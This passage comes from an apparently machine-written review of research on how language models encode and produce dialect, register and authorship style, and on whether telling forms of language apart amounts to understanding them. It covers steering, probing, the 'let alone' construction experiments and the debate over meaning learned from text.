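|---|---|---|
| English | −0.51 | yes |
| Hebrew | −0.40 | yes |
| Russian | −0.51 | yes |
| German | −0.46 | no |
| Japanese | −0.51 | no |
| Hindi | −0.43 | no |
| Thai | −0.50 | no |
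| Georgian | −0.33 | no |
| Amharic | −0.44 | no |

The effect also appears in languages with different scripts and from different families. Across the six new languages, the average rating fell from 0.55 at the formal extreme to 0.25 at the informal one. Steering strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ratings where the correlation is −0.5, and about a tenth in Georgian, where it is −0.33. Some of the remaining variation comes from the openings, a quarter of which were already informal, such as "Yo, that party was".

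A control test in English and German compared random features with the shared features, using only three widely spaced strengths. The correlation between strength and formality was close to zero for the random features, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the shared ones. Pushing the model in an arbitrary direction therefore does not make its writing less formal.

The ratings are less secure. For four languages, one fluent speaker rated 30 completions, and these ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Two people who rated the same texts agreed at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew, so GPT-4o-mini is a noticeably worse judge of Hebrew than a second person would be. Nobody checked its ratings in Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic. Systematic errors are a greater worry than random ones, which would weaken the correlations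 rather than create them. About 10% of the completions switched language, mostly to English and more often under informal steering, and GPT-4o-mini may rate a Thai sentence as informal just because it ends in English slang.

The features may also track the strong opinions that often accompany slang. Many of the slang senses express such an opinion, as "fire" does, while the literal senses seldom do. With informal steering, the English completion described the movie as "so good" and the Russian one included a word for "awesome", which could reflect informality, enthusiasm or both. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two senses differ in meaning, topic and feeling as well as register, and don't claim that their features are free of content. A useful test would compare enthusiastic formal sentences ("a magnificent achievement") with flat informal ones ("it's ok i guess"). Running it on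 the base version of Gemma would also show whether the shared features come from next-word prediction or from later training.

### Nationality and authorship

An experiment can successfully control for topic and still leave another shortcut. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had the small model Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles. They paired each of 45 writing tasks with six descriptions of academics, three British and three Chinese, so every topic occurred equally often with both nationalities.

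The researchers averaged the hidden states over the words that the model wrote and trained a linear probe to predict the nationality. At the best layer, the probe was 96.8% accurate in cross-validation and classified all 54 texts in a final held-out test correctly. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was at chance. Probes trained on one family of tasks were more than 84% accurate on another in five of six combinations and 59% accurate in the sixth.

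A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the finished texts did worse than guessing, at 37%, probably because of the balanced design. When the researchers hold back a British text, the remaining texts on the same task tend to include more Chinese than British ones, so a classifier that matches texts by subject picks the wrong nationality. The probe succeeded despite the same disadvantage, so the hidden states clearly encode nationality.

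Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes different cultural patterns of writing, which barely show in the text. At the positions where the probe responded most strongly, British texts had more hedges (words like "perhaps") than Chinese texts, 3.4% against 2.3%. In the full texts, 6.6% of British sentences and 8.3% of Chinese sentences contained a hedge, but this difference could be due to chance, and no other feature differed reliably.

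A simpler explanation is that the probe detected the nationality stated in the prompt, which attention can carry into the hidden state of every word the model writes. The researchers left the prompt's own words out of the average, but that doesn't prevent this. They could run the probe again while the model reads the finished texts without the prompt. If accuracy dropped to chance, the original probe was detecting the assigned nationality and not a way of writing. They also didn't alter the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the information affects the text.

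Work on individual authors has begun to use stricter comparisons. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained authorship probes on the base and final versions of models from six families. It compared these probes with classifiers that use letter sequences, word sequences or 14 surface measures such as sentence length and punctuation, and with a probe on the model's unprocessed input. Most dialect probes lack these baselines. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) probed for nine such surface properties at each layer of models built for authorship tasks.

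Steering experiments suggest that an author's style has several dimensions. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) derived a separate direction for each of several aspects of rhetoric. The directions shared a large component, and each had a smaller component specific to its aspect. Combining them helped most with styles that involve several aspects. For styles defined by one attribute, steering did about as well as an ordinary prompt. This resembles Biber's analysis, which defines a register by its position on several dimensions rather than by any single feature. Yang and Carpuat found that prompting a model to describe an author in Biber's terms helped it imitate the author while preserving the meaning of the text.

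### How model prose differs from human registers

Counting Biber's features in model output avoids the question of what a probe has learned. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) took 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and transcribed speech, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. The researchers gave six models the first passage and prompted them to write 500 more words in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the original author's second passage, so that topic and register stayed nearly constant.

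GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used 2.1 times as many nominalisations and about half as many passives that don't name who acted. The word "tapestry", which is unremarkable in a novel but odd in a news report, appeared in 23% of its texts, and it used the word 155 times as often as people did.

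Llama 3 base models, which are trained on raw text without instruction tuning, used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions departed much further from those rates, in the same noun-heavy direction as GPT-4o. A simple classifier that adds up weighted features could tell tuned models from people with roughly 93–98% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base models. Feature use was similar in the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

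The test favours base models in one respect, because they were trained to continue passages. But the tuned models saw the same passage and had explicit instructions to match its style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar method and scaled each difference by how much two consecutive human passages differ. Their *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises that work and reports that base models generally came closer to human style, and that models did better in English than in Czech. The departures from human style varied with the model and the genre, so they found no single "AI language".

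Nieth and colleagues set a harder task by describing a situation without giving a sample. For conversation, the prompt described the speakers and the topic, and the model had to work out how such people would talk. Seven instruction-tuned models wrote in five registers: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. The researchers compared 600 texts per model and register with human ones, using all 67 features:

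distance² = average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two model texts − 2 × average similarity of a human and a model text

The result is close to zero if the two collections have the same mix of features. Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from human texts by more than that in every register, and by much more in conversation than in how-to articles. The models' conversations were less involved than real ones on Biber's scale. Showing a model up to three human examples sometimes narrowed the gap but never closed it. Larger models were not consistently better, and the ranking of the models changed with the register.

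The models also showed less variety than people in four of the five registers. In the fifth, conversation, they showed more variety than the human transcripts. A model that wrote the same average news report 600 times could match the human average on every feature but would show no variety.

### Models do change register

Tuned models change their wording considerably from one situation to another, although these results might suggest that they ignore register. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, mainly studied models' preferences between countries. Five models answered questions such as which of two countries has "better vibes", and explained their reasoning in a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script, or without any particular task. The questions were the same in every setting, so the researchers could compare formality while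 holding the topics constant.

They counted six markers: words of Latin origin, long words, nominalisations, passives, phrases that cite a source, and contractions, which indicate informality. School essays were the most formal and video scripts the least. Contractions were 5 to 10 times as common in the Reddit posts and video scripts as in answers with no stated task. Those answers resembled the news articles and school essays, so the default was itself a formal register rather than a midpoint between formal and informal.

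Topic affected the same markers. Answers to questions about democracy and life expectancy contained about 60% more long words and nominalisations than answers to questions about vibes or beauty, whatever the setting. A writer discussing life expectancy can hardly avoid the long word "expectancy". Feature counts therefore only partly solve the topic problem, and a comparison of formality still needs matched questions.

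The wording of a prompt can also affect how formal a model's writing is. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), prompts with features typical of men's writing produced more formal emails, job applications and resignation letters than prompts with features typical of women's writing. Politeness depended on the kind of document rather than on these features.

Trhlik and colleagues found that models adjust in the expected direction, but they did not compare the models with people, so their results don't show whether the models adjust enough. *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)* (2026), a small study of Polish emails, suggests that models don't adjust enough in informal situations. When the situation called for little formality, model-written emails met the study's criterion less often than human ones. But only 108 of the 420 emails met the criterion, so it may be too strict to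 measure what readers would accept.

### Why a model can recognise a register and still miss it

A model can keep its full ability to tell registers apart and still write within a narrow range. Suppose a base model chooses between casual and dense wording, and gives dense wording a probability of 20% after a chat and 90% after an essay (these numbers are invented). The odds of dense wording are then 0.25 after the chat and 9 after the essay, which is 36 times as high.

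Now say that people who rate answers prefer dense wording, and that training on their ratings multiplies its odds by 10 in every situation:

| Dense wording | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| After a chat | 20% | 71% |
| After an essay | 90% | 99% |

The odds are now 2.5 and 90, still a factor of 36 apart, so the model responds to the difference between a chat and an essay as strongly as before. But the gap between its chats and its essays has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 28, and its chats now read more like essays. A probe could identify the register perfectly in both models.

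Real tuning is less uniform, but the pattern fits the evidence. Trhlik and colleagues found that tuned models order the settings sensibly, and Reinhart and colleagues found that tuning pushes Llama away from human rates. Steering shows that Gemma can still write far more casually than it normally does. In a control experiment by Kialy and colleagues, its English completions had an average formality of 0.42 without steering and 0.17 with strong informal steering. *Represented but misread* makes a similar argument about authorship, that later training changes how models use information they still represent.

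Models differ most from people in conversation, and tuning may not be the only cause. Everyday talk is also scarce in web text. Myntti and colleagues counted interviews and speeches, but these made up a small share of their collection and are not much like casual talk between friends. Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, because these tend not to follow instructions. Having the base and tuned versions of one model continue the same transcript, as in the test suggested for dialect, would help separate the effect of tuning from that of scarce training data.

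When language models revise a text, their preference for dense prose is strong enough to override its original register. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models making minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while people who revised essays changed the share of any word class by less than about 5%. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If developers train future base models on such text, those models will have fewer differences between registers to learn from.

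## Does separating forms of language amount to understanding them?

"Understand" can mean several things, even for a single phrase. Someone who understands "let alone" can use it correctly, as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". They know what it conveys, which here is that a huge rock is harder to lift. They know when it is fitting, for instance as a reply to a friend who wants help with a boulder. Some people can also explain the rule, though many fluent speakers can't. Each sense needs its own test:

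| Sense of "understand" | A test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Using the form correctly | Is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" more probable than the same sentence with "could"? |
| Knowing what it conveys | Does the sentence make "a huge rock is harder to lift" more probable? |
| Knowing when it is fitting | Does the model choose the form where people choose it in real conversations? |
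| Being able to explain it | Can the model state the rule, and does the stated rule work on new sentences? |

All four require a model to separate forms, but most of the experiments on dialect and register test only separation or use.

Of the four, explaining is the least useful as a test of the others. The 2025 commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* says that base models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, but White and Arase found that large ones can. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald discuss a harder question that critics put to models: if "glart" means both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, is "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" grammatical? Both are professional linguists, and they were not sure how to answer. They add that a model may use one system to answer questions about grammar and another to write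 ordinary text.

### One construction, tested for form and meaning

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of use and meaning in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*. In May 2026 they tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Linguists call these paired-focus constructions, because each compares two phrases on a scale and usually places the second higher. They are rare, with "let alone" occurring about three times per million tokens in the Pythia models' training text.

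To test knowledge of form, the team changed sentences in three ways that are acceptable with an ordinary conjunction but not with "let alone". They removed "not", joined two complete clauses, or moved the paired phrases to the front. A model passed an item if the change raised surprisal more with "let alone" than with the ordinary conjunction.

For meaning, the model read "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", and the team compared two follow-ups:

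- "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one."
- "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one."

A model that knows about rocks should prefer the first one anyway. The team therefore measured the preference twice, once after "let alone" and once after the same sentence with "or":

preference = surprisal of the "harder" follow-up − surprisal of the "easier" follow-up

The model passed if its preference was larger after "let alone" than after "or". For example, if "easier" is 8 times as probable as "harder" after "let alone" and 4 times as probable after "or", the preferences are 3 bits and 2 bits, so the model passes. The team used about 3,500 such pairs for each construction and balanced the word order and the words "easier" and "harder", so that favoring one word could not raise the score. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

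| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 260 billion | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| Pythia-1b | 1 billion | 260 billion | 97.5% | 71.3% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 160 billion | 96.2% | 64.9% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0% | 93.3% |
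| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 94.6% | 80.1% |

The Pythia models all learned from the same amount of text, so they show the effect of size most clearly. Even the smallest scored near the ceiling on form, while scores on meaning improved greatly but unevenly with size. Among all 36 models, most of those with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored near or below chance on meaning. The Ettin encoder, which fills in missing words as BERT does, succeeded on meaning despite being fairly small.

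The effect of training data is less clear. When the team analysed model size, training data and model type together, only size had a reliable effect. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was trained on about 19 times as much text as Pythia-12b but scored only 63.9% on meaning. However, these models differ in many other ways, and the study did not vary the amount of text alone.

The team also tested sentences that convey something absurd. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Pythia-12b usually shifted towards this false conclusion too, though somewhat less reliably. The conclusion's plausibility affected two Ettin models more, especially early in training. Pythia-12b is a base model, so its result is good evidence that a model can learn what a phrase conveys by predicting text, beyond learning facts about the world.

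However, the test measures only the direction of the shift, so the score does not show how firmly a model draws the conclusion. A model whose preference for "easier" rose from 4:1 after "or" to just 4.1:1 after "let alone" would pass, and it could score 100% with shifts that small.

Pythia-12b learned form long before meaning. Its gains in meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations between objects, but not with gains on BLiMP. Part of the delay may come from differences between the tests. A model can pass an item on form by learning that "let alone" follows words like "not", whereas the meaning items also require it to compare the sizes of rocks and relate size to effort.

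The paper also concludes that models trained on a child-sized amount of text fail to learn the meaning, but all 36 models it lists learned from at least 3 billion tokens. An earlier experiment, reported in *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. The researchers trained models on 100 million words in which "let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times. The models scored 88% to 99% on three tests of form. Models still learned these restrictions on form when the researchers removed "let alone" and related constructions from the training text.

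The same models scored 4.9% on meaning. The items were sentences like "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", where only the construction shows which pair costs more. A model had to be right both before and after the researchers swapped the colours, so guessing would score 25%. A model that picked the same colour both times would get one version wrong and score zero, which may be why these models did worse than chance. GPT-4.1 scored 94% when asked in a prompt, so the items are solvable, although it had learned from much more than raw text.

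### Choosing between "a" and "the"

A model that has learned what a form conveys may still use it in the wrong context. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) tested this with "a" and "the" in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*. Either word is grammatical before almost any singular noun, but usually only one fits the conversation. When a mother asks "Have you ever had an itch?", her child can answer "That's the itch over there", but "an itch" would be odd in that reply.

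The researchers took recordings of twelve children aged two to three and had 45 models choose between "a" and "the" at each place where a child had used one of them. One test checked whether a model combined both words with nouns as freely as a general rule would allow. The other measured how often the model switched from the word the mother had just used with the same noun. Adults talking to each other switch 21.5% of the time, and the children switched 22.6%.

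Thirty models passed the first test, but only two of them also passed the second, and those two were trained on far more words than a two-year-old hears. Models trained on 10 million words switched about 43% of the time, roughly twice as often as people did.

The narrow failures are weaker evidence. GPT-2 failed with a rate of 25.2%, and another model failed with 24.7% even though it matched the children's choices about 90% of the time. The researchers calculated the rates from probabilities, which penalises uncertainty. If a model always gave the fitting word a probability of 90%, its rate would be 0.215 × 0.9 + 0.785 × 0.1, or about 27%, and it would probably fail. The test also cannot detect a model that switches at the right rate in the wrong places. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are little evidence about current chatbots.

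Whether a form suits the occasion matters even more for dialect and register, where a form can be grammatical and clear but still inappropriate. Gemma made this kind of mistake when it played an interviewee and used "ain't" three times as often as real speakers.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them:

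M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller describe meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intention behind it. Understanding e means working out i. Intentions concern things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts or imaginary worlds. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that it gives a learner too little information to recover the pairs.

"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus listens to two English speakers exchange messages until it can predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult,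 the octopus can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks and the speaker asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller's second example uses Java to avoid the vagueness of everyday language. A model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what they do, has to run one and give the correct output. Bender and Koller accept that the test is unfair because the training data never included the outputs, but they argue that English text likewise leaves out what the words are about.

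The octopus story now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chatbots give sensible advice. But developers also train chatbots on human feedback and often on images, and Bender and Koller allow that such additions could teach some meaning. They also concede that public Java code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, although they think a learner would need help to recognise them. Their principle may hold for a learner that gets only form, but real training text contains more clues to meaning than the octopus had.

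In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that meaning depends mainly on a link to objects. They point out that "justice" refers to no object, and that a postage stamp could be made of glass, larger than a house or entirely electronic. People recognise all of these as stamps because of their role: someone pays for one so that a letter gets delivered. If a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a model can learn much of it from text.

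This reply works well for "let alone", which doesn't name anything and whose meaning is mostly what can be inferred from it. It should also work for habitual "be" in African American English. It works less well for "coconut", and Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks part of that concept, such as what a coconut looks like. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even a theory of meaning based on inference needs some link between language and the world, such as the link between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat".

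Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with a proof by Gödel. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but his word "Peano" still refers to him because other people's use of the name traces back to him. If ants happened to draw the same sentence in sand, they would not refer to anyone. A model's training text also comes from people whose words have such histories, so the model's words may refer in the same way Luke's do.

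Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether models belong to the community of speakers in the required way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the philosopher Hilary Putnam required certain intentions, such as intending to use a word for the same stuff as other speakers do. Without such intentions, an inherited link to the world may not be enough.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they address a different question from Bender and Koller, who ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words refer to anything. Most people who say "elm" refer to elms even though they can't pick one out, so referring to something requires very little understanding of it.

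Part of this disagreement is about what "understand" means. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Language and thought

Understanding a lease takes knowledge of grammar, rent and what people can demand from each other. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and guessing what other people think.

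Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between language and thought on evidence from the human brain. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their language after a stroke but can still play chess and do arithmetic. Brain scans also show that the areas that respond to sentences do not respond to sums or logic puzzles. The researchers warn against assuming that a fluent system must think well, or that a system that thinks badly must know little about language.

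Mahowald and colleagues' evidence that models lacked functional competence is now out of date. It included GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition and GPT-4's with larger numbers, and the models of 2026 do far harder mathematics. But Mahowald and colleagues expected that models would need special training or separate modules, such as calculators, in addition to next-word prediction to acquire such abilities. Developers have since added both, so the success of current models doesn't contradict that view.

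In studies that follow a model through training, the model still learns form first. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 passed 80% on the BLiMP grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score steadily above chance on questions about what a person with a false belief would think. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares a model's hidden states with activity in the two halves of the human brain. A difference between the halves appeared between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, when the model began to write well-formed text. The model's scores on mathematics and common sense showed no matching change.

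Different timing doesn't prove that a model uses separate parts for the two abilities, because harder skills take longer to learn in any system. Tracing which parts each ability uses would give more direct evidence. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) cites work by Hanna and colleagues that found evidence of such a separation.

The line between formal and functional competence is also hard to draw for meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count meaning that comes from words and how they are combined as formal, and general knowledge as functional. The "let alone" items require both, since a model has to know that the phrase after "let alone" ranks higher and that heavy things are hard to lift.

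The distinction therefore still justifies testing the two abilities separately, though it no longer reliably predicts what models can't do. It also suggests two possible reasons why models are less accurate on questions in African American English. They might misread the dialect's grammar, or read it correctly and then reason less well.

### Understanding language and explaining people

Whether a model understands language is a separate question from whether it explains how people do. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly but does not explain how children learn to multiply. Conversely, the tiny Pythia model in which a distant plural noun affected the wrong verb understands very little, but its error suggests a hypothesis about similar errors in people.

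The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir deny that language models are theories of human grammar. One of Katzir's reasons is that models can't tell grammar from likelihood, but this has become harder to defend since probes found a separate signal for grammar. Another reason, which *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024) summarises, concerns the difference between competence (what speakers know) and performance (what they manage to do with it). People stumble over "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". Many linguists say the grammar allows this sentence but people's memory fails. A theory that separates knowledge from memory can make that claim, but a model's low probability for the sentence doesn't show whether knowledge or memory is responsible.

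*Modelling Language* (2024) discusses a proposal that treats an untrained network design as a theory of which grammars are possible, and the trained network as the grammar of one language, though it acknowledges that calling a chatbot a theory may seem odd. It also considers models as theories of a language in the external sense, meaning what people say and write rather than what is in their minds. This sense suits dialect and register quite well, since Grieve and colleagues define a variety as a population of texts. A model could describe how the language of leases differs from that of chats without being a theory of anyone's mind.

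Futrell and Mahowald defended the use of language models in linguistics in a 2025 article. In their 2026 reply to critics, they argue that models "do not replace linguistic theories" but can serve as model systems, much as fruit flies do in genetics. Experiments on fruit flies can test theories of heredity.

They reject what they call the String Statistics Strawman, the argument that models can't represent language because language has hidden structure and models learn from the statistics of word strings. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can infer structure that its input never displays. Children do this when they learn grammar from a stream of sound, without hearing sentence trees. The swaps and patches that change a model's verb from "is" to "are" provide evidence that models infer some of this structure too.

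*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) calls the models "useless for linguistics", partly because they need so much data and don't develop the way children do. Other critics point out that two systems can behave alike but work differently. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models and people do work differently, even on tasks that involve only the form of language.

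Despite these objections, a network with no built-in grammar could refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, even if it worked nothing like a brain. To show that children learn a rule the same way the network does, researchers would also need evidence from children, such as the same errors at the same stages of learning.

### From "separable" to "understood"

Evidence from earlier experiments indicates that separating forms of language does not by itself show understanding. A probe that identifies a dialect does not show it, because a program that counts letter sequences can also identify Arabic dialects, and nobody would say that it understands Arabic. Correct use does not show it either, since Pythia-160m scores 98% on the form of paired-focus constructions but below chance on their meaning.

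Changing a model's hidden states gives stronger evidence that the model uses a distinction, but not that it understands what the distinction means. If a change turns "is" into "are", it shows that the model uses grammatical number to choose a verb, which it could do without understanding what "two keys" means. A model can also draw wrong conclusions from a form of language. The models that linked African American English to laziness had distinguished the dialect from standard English, but they used the difference to draw a prejudiced conclusion about its speakers.

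Combining the tests on one form would make a much stronger case. For habitual "be", researchers could take a base model and check four things:

1. It prefers "He be walking to school every day" to "He be walking to school right now", by more than the frequency of the two endings explains, and with many different verbs.
2. "He be driving" makes "He drives a lot" more probable, and "He is at the wheel now" less probable, than "He is driving" does.
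3. It uses the form in conversations where native speakers find it natural, and about as often as they do.
4. Swapping the part of the hidden state that separates "be driving" from "is driving" changes which follow-up the model expects.

The fourth check matters most for distinguishing understanding from mere separation, because it would connect the model's internal distinction to what the sentence conveys. The paired-focus study covers only the first two checks, and none of the dialect experiments covers all four for a single feature.

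Bender and Koller could still object that every check stays within language. To answer this, researchers could test a model that also accepts images. They would show it a picture of a taxi driver asleep at home and a picture of a child steering a go-kart, then ask, "Who be driving?" The model should choose the taxi driver, because "be" here marks a habitual action. Success would show that the model connects the form to something outside text, but not that it learned the connection from text alone.
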